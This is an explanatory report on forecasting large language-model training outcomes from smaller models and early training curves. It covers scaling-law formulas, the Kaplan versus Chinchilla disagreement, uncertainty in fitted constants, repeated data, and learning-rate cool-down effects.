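# Predicting AI evaluation results from smaller and shorter runs

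## What is being predicted, and why not wait for the full run?

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and testing it can add days. Developers therefore try to predict the result by training smaller models, watching the early part of a long run, or giving the model a shortened test, and then extending the trend to the full-size case. Much of this work is called "scaling laws", after the fitted formulas that give a model's error or score as a function of its size, its data or the computation used to train it. The *target run* is the large or long training run whose result someone wants to predict. A *small run* is one that uses less computation and provides evidence for the prediction.

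### Making and testing a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a very long sequence of multiplications and additions. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers in the network called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

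The search begins with pretraining. The network receives text from an enormous collection and produces probabilities for each next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

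Post-training then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, or from a check of correctness where the task allows one, as in mathematics and programming. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so they pay for testing repeatedly.

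For pretraining the standard measure is the loss. Developers set aside text that the model never trains on, look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, and average the negative logarithm:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

The technical name for this loss is cross-entropy, and lower is better. A model's loss would be 0 if it gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 2.30 if it gave each of them a probability of 1/10. Some papers instead report perplexity, which Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, defines as e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, about the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The average loss is steady because it is taken over so much text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reserved 660 million tokens for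 testing.

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so developers measure that with benchmarks. A benchmark score is the share of tasks in a fixed test that the model gets right, and it is a much coarser measure than the loss. On a test of 200 questions, a model with an even chance on each will typically score about 3.5 percentage points above or below its true level through luck alone. Marking is also usually all or nothing, so a model can get closer to a correct answer for a long time before its score changes, whereas the loss changes with every small shift in probability.

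The last quantity is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple rule for estimating it. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. For example, the company Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3* (2025), a small model by the standards of the leading companies, with 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²³ operations.

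### The power law

As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a particular curve, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, writes as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor that the curve approaches but never goes below. There must be such a floor because no model could guess every next word of a text it has never seen. The excess loss, L − L∞, is the curve's height above the floor. A sets how large the excess loss is at the start of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. This is a power law because multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies the excess loss by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts.

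In an invented example, the floor is 1.8, the smallest run has an excess loss of 1.6, and α is about 0.15, so every hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Excess loss | Loss | Perplexity | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 30.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 13.5 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 4 | −0.40 |
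| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 6 | −0.70 |

On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that drops steeply and then seems to go flat. In the last two columns, each step of 2 in one comes with a drop of 0.30 in the other. This is because taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A power law is therefore a straight line on log-log axes, where each tick multiplies the value by a fixed amount, and a straight line is easy to extend. A developer who had done only the first three runs would predict a loss of 2.0 for the fourth. That forecast has an *extrapolation factor* of 100, which is the compute of the target run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit.

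The table also shows how dearly progress comes. The last hundredfold increase in compute buys a reduction of 0.2. Real exponents are of this modest kind or smaller: Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided data was not the limit. Their formulas left out the floor, although they noted that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero. (If there is a floor and one plots the whole loss without subtracting it, the line bends, so a fit also has to estimate where the floor lies.)

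Researchers found the power law by measurement, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that a neural network will follow it. Kaplan and colleagues measured trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, but a forecast still assumes that the power law continues past the last measured point.

### Three directions of extrapolation

Most of the literature extrapolates from small models to large ones. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as "derisking" an expensive run, since a mistake in a small run costs little. SmolLM3's developers, for example, tested ideas mainly on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). Each of these test runs took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, and the target run was more than 700 times as large.

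One can also extrapolate within a single run by extending the early part of its learning curve, which plots the model's loss or score against its training steps. The model's size stays fixed, unlike in comparisons between models of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues reported that they could roughly predict the loss after much longer training this way. A team can make this kind of forecast while the target run is under way.

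The remaining direction concerns the test itself, which can take a long time even after training is over. In *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, the system under test may use 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of wall-clock time on one attempt. Ten attempts in a row could take fifty days. It would be useful to predict a model's performance on long tasks from its performance on short ones, or its performance over many attempts from just a few.

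If a model's chance of success on a single attempt at a task, its pass rate, is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is called pass@k. A pass rate of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. But a pass rate that low is hard to measure, because twenty attempts would produce no successes about four times out of five, and the tester could not then tell 1 percent from zero. Over a whole benchmark, tasks differ in difficulty and the calculation is less simple, but there are still regularities. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which pass@k grew log-linearly with k, meaning that each doubling of the number of attempts added a similar amount to the score. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the score cannot exceed 100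 percent.

### What the forecast is for

People make these forecasts in order to decide something, and the decision determines how good the forecast has to be.

Teams often have to choose between methods, such as two mixtures of training data or two network layouts, and want the one that will do better at full size. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas) presents extrapolation from easier-to-train models as an efficient way to make such choices. The SmolLM3 team found in small runs that a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another, performed as well as the standard version, and adopted it.

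A team must also choose the model size and amount of training data for the target run. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, the compute used to train SmolLM3 could also have trained a model ten times as large on a tenth of the text. Developers routinely use small runs to estimate which split gives the lower loss. But *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys such studies and finds that they reached different conclusions about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. It points to differences in the equation, the training setup and the fitting method.

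Once the target run has started, developers have to decide whether to let it continue. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* recounts that the SmolLM3 team had to restart its run after 1 trillion tokens, one eleventh of the way through. Such episodes are rarely published because most research reports, in the words of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), "only show what worked".

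To choose between methods, a team only needs to rank them correctly. Suppose small runs lead a team to expect a loss of 2.20 from data mixture A and 2.25 from mixture B, but the full runs would give 2.30 and 2.35. Both forecasts are off by 0.10, but the team still picks the better mixture because the error is the same for both and cancels out. If the team had promised its management a loss of 2.20, however, the same error would matter, because getting from 2.30 down to 2.20 takes more than four times the compute on the curve in the table above.

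Predicting which method will score higher is less demanding than predicting the scores, but it can still be hard. If two methods differ by 0.005, an independent error of 0.01 in each forecast can reverse their order. The order may also change with scale. Researchers call the compute at which a method that was worse in small runs becomes the better one a *crossover*. If a team compares methods only below the crossover, more precise measurements won't reveal the change. Choosing a run's model size and amount of data is also mostly a ranking problem, in which the options are the many ways to split one budget. Deciding whether to stop a run requires a predicted score if the test is whether the final score will reach some threshold, though a team with a sound earlier run can simply compare the two curves at the same step.

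### The cost of waiting

Testing ten ideas one after another in full runs of three months each would take two and a half years. Testing them side by side would take ten times as many chips. Runs have also been getting longer. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It puts the sensible limit at around nine months, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Longer runs also cost more when they fail. Before spending that much, "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing", says Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

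Spending figures fit that advice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, compared with 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as small runs. The proportions also vary by project. For SmolLM3, experiments and debugging cost a little over half as much as the final run.

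So research can still take a lot of compute even when each run takes little, and AI researchers repeatedly mention experiments when interviewers ask what holds them up. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that every colleague had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main remaining constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The thought experiment partly builds in this answer, because it multiplies thinking about 900-fold while compute grows only at its usual rate. For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers a more open question about obstacles to automating their work, and three raised compute. One described keeping a large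 spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was due to run. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) counted compute as a limiting factor in 11 of 25 later interviews, held in August and September 2025. None of these samples is random, and all three studies asked about automating research, not about forecasting.

The Forethought interviews are the most useful of the three on small runs. The researchers said small runs were already standard practice and were limited more by the time it takes to write the code than by compute. Their estimates of how much more could be gained by moving experiments to smaller scales ranged from 5 percent to tenfold. One cautioned that training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, in which case a team that tested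 it only on those models would have discarded it.

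## How well can training loss be predicted from smaller models?

Developers can predict pretraining loss closely when they train the small runs and the target run in the same way. In the best-known case, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). But the constants in the fitted formulas are much less certain than the curves those formulas produce over the measured range. Flaws in how researchers trained and measured small runs have also led several developers to build models of the wrong size.

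### Two formulas for the loss

The simpler formula gives the loss as a function of compute alone:

L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

This is the power law from the previous section, with a in place of A, b in place of α and c for the irreducible loss.

Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7, and two small runs reach losses of 3.7 at 10¹⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations) of compute and 2.7 at 10²¹. The excess over the irreducible loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves it. The predicted loss is then 1.7 + 0.5 = 2.2 after another hundredfold increase and 1.7 + 0.25 = 1.95 after one more. If the developer leaves out the irreducible loss and fits a plain power law to the same two runs, each hundredfold increase multiplies the whole loss by 2.7/3.7, or about 0.73.

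| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, with a floor of 1.7 | Loss, with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (measured) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 2.2 | 1.97 |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 1.95 | 1.44 |

Both curves pass exactly through the two small runs, so those runs can't show which curve is better. A curve with any other floor below 2.7 could fit them too. At 10²⁵ FLOP the forecasts are 0.51 apart, and the curve without a floor predicts a loss that no model could reach. A third run at 10²³ FLOP would distinguish between the curves, but it would use a hundred times as much compute as the second.

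Published exponents differ partly because some fits include a floor and others don't. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares the exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues found without a floor to the 0.178 implied by a later study that included one. It attributes the gap to the missing floor, the smaller models in the earlier study, and that study's way of counting parameters.

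The later study is by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), and people usually call it "Chinchilla" after the model it produced. It used a formula that separates model size from data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent every pattern in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on too little text. The developer estimates the constants A, B, α and β from small runs.

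This formula also gives the best way to split a compute budget. Under C ≈ 6ND, making the model 1 percent larger leaves about 1 percent fewer tokens. A larger model is worth having until the loss it saves in the N term equals the loss it adds in the D term, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Solving for the two quantities gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and the model and its data should grow at the same rate. When every run uses the best split of compute between model size and data, the excess loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This is a power law in compute alone, so the two formulas agree in that case.

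### Fitting a curve, step by step

A developer first fixes what the smaller runs will share with the target run, including the network architecture, the data mixture, the tokenizer and the held-out text used to measure loss.

The choice of small runs depends on which curve the developer is fitting. For L(C), the developer only needs to train models of several sizes with the same number of tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, models with 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters would get 2, 6 and 20 billion tokens, and their compute would run from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. If the ratio varied between runs, the curve would mix the effect of more compute with the effect of splitting it differently between parameters and tokens. For L(N, D), the developer has to vary the ratio, because at a constant ratio the two terms shrink together and are very hard to tell apart. Hoffmann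 and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments) change with model size. The developer should therefore keep every run equally well tuned instead of using the same values throughout. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tried many combinations of the two on models of 5 million to 108 million parameters. They fitted power laws to the best values and used those to set the values for larger models. This search used about as much compute as a set of scaling-law runs.

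*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual way to find the constants, which goes back to Hoffmann and colleagues. For a trial set of constants, the paper takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss for each run. It then applies the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to larger ones, so that one odd run cannot distort the whole fit. A search routine gradually adjusts the constants to reduce the average penalty. Because this search can get stuck on a poor answer, the standard procedure for L(N, D) repeats it from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result.

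The last step is to test the curve on a larger run that was not used in the fit. In the example above, the developer would fit the runs up to 10²¹ FLOP, write down a forecast for 10²³ and compare it with a real run. This tests the curve only over that distance, and a curve that holds at an extrapolation factor of 10 may still fail at 1,000.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted L(C), including an irreducible loss, to their results. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, OpenAI forecast its final loss without using any partial results from the run. It reports that the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". The extrapolation factor was at least 10,000. The two curves in the worked example move 0.51 apart over a factor of 10,000.

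OpenAI measured this loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. If held-out text resembled the training data too closely, a change that only helps a model memorise would look like a real improvement. OpenAI staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* gave this reason and said the internal codebase was still their best held-out text.

The forecast is good evidence that loss can follow a power law over four orders of magnitude of compute. It is less clear how precise such forecasts are in general, because OpenAI gave no numerical error and this was one run, measured on one kind of text. OpenAI had also worked hard to make its training system behave predictably at different sizes, and a team with a less consistent system should expect larger errors. A forecast of loss also does not by itself show how well the model will do on benchmarks, which Gadre and colleagues tried to predict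 with a second power law.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer following the first rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many tokens, while one following the second would increase both by a factor of 3.2. The gap widens as compute increases. With 10,000 times the compute, the first developer would make the model about 830 times as large and use only 12 times as many tokens, while the second would increase both by a factor of 100.

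According to Porian and colleagues, the first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the second rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, but performed better.

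According to the formula, Gopher was large enough, and most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the extra loss from limited model size is 0.05 for Gopher and 0.08 for Chinchilla, and the extra loss from limited data is 0.13 for Gopher and 0.08 for Chinchilla. The total predicted loss, including E, is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla.

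Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study went wrong because it didn't match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from a setup close to the one Kaplan and colleagues used, changed one thing at a time, and estimated the exponent of the best model size after each change.

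| Setup, with changes added in order | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

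The starting exponents are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their fixed batch size.

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for every possible token. Leaving it out of the compute count understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the study and about 90 percent for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over about the first 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. For many small models, this warmup was longer than the best length of the whole run, so they needed extra tokens just to get past it. At low compute budgets, the best choice therefore seemed to be a very small model trained on a lot of text, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with budget than it really does.

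Adding learning-rate decay changed the exponent by only 0.03. In their final setup, Porian and colleagues used a constant learning rate and still got Chinchilla's exponent. So learning-rate decay, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, accounts for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song reach the same exponent in fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into a list of numbers. These are a small share of a large model's parameters, but Pearce and Song estimate that they make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues included models with as few as 768 parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models in that size range, and counted parameters without the embeddings. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan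 and colleagues published. They then trained five models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian and colleagues disagree with Pearce and Song about how much of the gap between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's exponents comes from how parameters were counted. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they trained models of up to 901 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's largest had 4.6 million and their main result is a simulation. Both studies support Chinchilla's exponent and find that the learning-rate schedule matters little.

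This history also shows that a good fit to small runs is poor evidence on its own. In the setup closest to Kaplan and colleagues, the power law explained at least 99.8 percent of the variation in the best model size (R² ≥ 0.998), yet its exponent was far too high. The errors changed smoothly with model size, so they changed the slope of the line without scattering the points around it. Flawed small runs can also distort a loss forecast. Porian and colleagues found that better warmup and tuning lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only slightly in large ones. A curve fitted to badly tuned small runs will therefore fall too steeply and predict too low a loss for the target run.

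### How certain are the constants?

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, compared models of different sizes at fixed compute, and fitted L(N, D) directly. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the constants from the third method implied about 70.

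Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures and repeated the third fit. They traced the discrepancy to how Hoffmann and colleagues had programmed the fit. The code averaged the penalty over all runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the search routine stopped before it reached the best constants. A lead author from the original team confirmed this. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself changes the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The repeated fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

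The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to 4,000 random resamples of the data, and got an exponent of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02. Some other constants are much less certain. For example, the estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

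Other choices in the fit also matter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) is mainly about biases in the fixed-compute method, but it also fits L(N, D) to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. The table compares three sets of constants from the same experiments and the losses they give for a model in the middle of the measured range and for Chinchilla.

| Source of the constants | E | α | β | Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
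|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.53 | 1.97 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 2.52 | 2.02 |

The three sets of constants predict nearly the same loss for the 1-billion-parameter model. At Chinchilla's size, with almost 5,000 times the compute, their predictions differ by up to 0.10. A curve that falls slowly toward a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly toward a high floor over the range that anyone has measured, and the two only diverge beyond that range.

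*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes an interactive simulation in which readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the amount of noise and the range of runs in the fit, and see how small changes lead to very different curves and forecasts. The worked example shows the same effect. On the curve with a floor of 1.7, runs at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP have losses of 3.7, 3.1142 and 2.7, and three runs are just enough to determine a, b and c. Rounding the middle loss to 3.11 moves the estimated floor from 1.70 to 1.77. If noise instead lowers the last loss by 0.01, the estimated floor is 1.58 and the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.88, while raising it by 0.01 gives 1.81 and 2.01.

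Errors in the measured losses matter much less when the runs span a wider range of compute. With the three runs at 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, the same error of 0.01 in the last loss gives a floor of 1.66 or 1.74 and a forecast of 1.93 or 1.97, depending on the direction of the error. Real fits use many more runs, which averages out random noise but not an error that all the small runs share.

Researchers also have to choose which formula to fit. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose a different function of N and D, called Farseer, and report that it fits measured losses significantly better than Chinchilla's.

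Uncertainty in the constants matters less for choosing a model size than for forecasting the loss. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the constants in the last row of the table put the best ratio at about 6 tokens per parameter. If Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are the true ones, training at 6 tokens per parameter would raise the loss by only 0.003 above the best possible, and training at 70 would raise it by 0.004. Near the best split between parameters and tokens, one term in the loss formula falls almost as fast as the other rises, so the loss hardly changes. Making up the difference would still take 11 to 17 percent more compute, which is a lot of money on a large run. Using the wrong constants to forecast the loss would give an error ten times as large as these increases in loss.

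### When the data has to be repeated

Chinchilla's formula assumes that the model is trained on each token exactly once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that good text is often too scarce for this, so developers train on the same text for several passes, called epochs.

One way to adapt the formula is to replace D with an effective amount of data. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model makes R passes over it, then

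D_eff = U + U · r · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))

where r is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If r is 15, for illustration, four passes are worth as much as 3.7 passes' worth of new text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 and 40 are worth 14.9. No number of passes is worth more than 16. This is close to what Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their results, about four passes do almost no harm compared with new text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16, and they end at 40. The 2026 paper extends the approach to training mixtures in which only one part is unlimited and the others are very scarce, a case that it describes as under-explored.

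With effective data alone, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models can overfit, which means that they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting new text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, use a formula with a separate term for this:

P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

The term is zero for a single pass. It grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. The large models that Chinchilla's formula would favour at high compute are therefore most at risk when text is scarce.

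The harm from repeating data depends on the training settings. Weight decay discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero, and Vegesna and colleagues found that its best value rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes over the data. Earlier formulas, based on runs with fixed weight decay, predict that the loss on a limited dataset will eventually rise as compute grows. When Vegesna and colleagues adjusted weight decay and averaged the predictions of several models, the loss kept falling. The fixed weight decay had suited only some of the runs and so produced a misleading trend, as the warmup did in the Kaplan study.

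Vegesna and colleagues tested their rule for choosing these settings at 16 times the compute of the runs used to derive it, and the resulting loss was within 0.01 of the best they could find. This supports using the rule to choose settings, but it is weaker evidence that the formula can predict the loss itself. They also extrapolate the formula to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP. The total parameter count it gives there, across all the models in the average, is about 7,000 times the 250 billion given by Chinchilla's ratio. One of the datasets in their experiments has 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 5 trillion, so a successful test at 16 times the compute is weak evidence for extrapolating that far.

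## Can the end of a run be predicted from its beginning?

The final loss of a pretraining run is often predictable to within 1 percent long before the run ends, but extending the early curve by eye gives the wrong answer. Developers raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) in a short warmup and later lower it, often to near zero, and the loss drops faster while they are lowering it. Anyone who simply continues the early curve misses this drop and forecasts too high a loss. (Reinforcement learning curves usually track a score instead of a loss, and need other formulas.)

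### Why the loss drops late

Developers set the learning rate for every step in advance with a schedule. A cosine schedule lowers the rate from its peak over the whole run, following half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a cool-down at the end, typically the last 10 to 20 percent.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to going down a slide. The model moves downhill but also swings from side to side because its steps are large. Smaller steps reduce the swing, and the loss drops suddenly. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds the same sudden drop in a formula from the theory of much simpler, bowl-shaped problems.

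Tissue and colleagues give a formula for the loss at any step:

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, which is roughly how far the parameters have moved. S₂ grows each time the learning rate is reduced, mostly over the next thousand or so steps, because the loss responds to the learning rate with a delay. For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the fitted values were L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411.

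The table below applies these constants to two cases. The middle column gives the loss at a given step while the learning rate is still at its peak. The right-hand column gives the final loss of a run planned to end at that step, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of the run.

| Step | Loss with the learning rate still at its peak | Final loss of a run that ends here |
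|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.921 | 2.892 |
| 20,000 | 2.828 | 2.778 |
| 30,000 | 2.788 | 2.729 |
| 40,000 | 2.765 | 2.701 |
| 50,000 | 2.749 | 2.682 |

Suppose a developer is at step 40,000 of a 50,000-step run and is about to start the cool-down. The loss is 2.765, and extending the curve gives a forecast of 2.749 for the end of the run, but the run will end at 2.682. Without a cool-down, reaching that loss would take about 215,000 steps.

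The opposite mistake is to compare a mid-run loss with a scaling law fitted to finished runs. At step 40,000, the loss in the developer's run is 0.064 higher than that of a finished run of the same length, so a healthy run looks like a bad one. The gap also changes with run length, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

### Cool-down branches

A developer can measure the missing drop directly. The developer keeps the main run at a constant learning rate and periodically saves a copy of the model. From each copy, the developer trains a short, separate branch in which the learning rate falls to zero, while the main run continues unchanged. The loss at the end of the branch is the loss the run would have reached if it had been planned to stop there.

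Training the five finished runs in the table separately would take 150,000 steps. One run at constant learning rate up to step 40,000, with five branches, gives the same five losses in 70,000 steps. The saving grows with the number of points. Tissue and colleagues calculate that getting a hundred evenly spaced final losses with 10 percent cool-downs would take 11.8 percent as many steps as with separate cosine runs.

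Branches are of little use if a constant learning rate followed by a cool-down gives worse models than the usual cosine schedule. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared the two, tuning the peak learning rate for both, and found that a cool-down over the last 20 percent of training matched cosine almost perfectly at several run lengths. In a run of 20 billion tokens, a cool-down over only the last 5 percent came close.

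The branches should use the same kind of cool-down as the target run. In a test with 50,000 steps, Tissue and colleagues found that a cool-down that starts steeply did better than a cosine-shaped one when the cool-down took up 10 percent of the run, but worse when it took up 50 percent. A branch only shows what the run would score if it stopped around that point. To forecast the score at a later end point, the developer has to fit a curve to several branches and extend it, and the curve's floor and exponent are uncertain.

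### Formulas that include the schedule

A formula like the one above can replace most of the branches because it uses every point of a learning curve, not just the last. Tissue and colleagues fitted theirs to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. It then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, with an average error of about 0.2 percent, or roughly 0.005 at these losses.

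Besides the beginning of a run, these forecasts need at least one run or branch in which the learning rate has already come down. While the learning rate is constant, S₂ is zero, so C can't be estimated from the data. The constants also apply only to one model size, batch size, peak learning rate and dataset, although an extended version of the formula adds model size.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, looked more closely at how the loss falls after a cut in the learning rate. They trained a model at one rate, abruptly switched to a lower one, and compared the result with a run that stayed at the higher rate. The benefit grew to about 0.09 and then levelled off, but more slowly than the exponential approach that the earlier formula implies. Their own formula is

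L(t) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − B · Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) · [1 − (1 + C · S_k / η_k^γ)^(−β)]

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k and S_k is the sum of the learning rates from step k to the current step t. (S₁ also includes the warmup.) Each cut in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the size of the cut. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of that reduction reached by step t. It starts near 0 and approaches 1 along a power law.

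Luo and colleagues fitted both formulas to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, then used them to predict the loss under other schedules and in runs of up to 72,000 steps. For a model with 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.0053 with the new formula and 0.0071 with the older one. Repeating a run of a smaller model with different random seeds changed its loss by about 0.001, which no forecast could predict. Both formulas' errors were larger than that, so there is some room for improvement. They also reported slightly larger errors for long runs and high peak learning rates.

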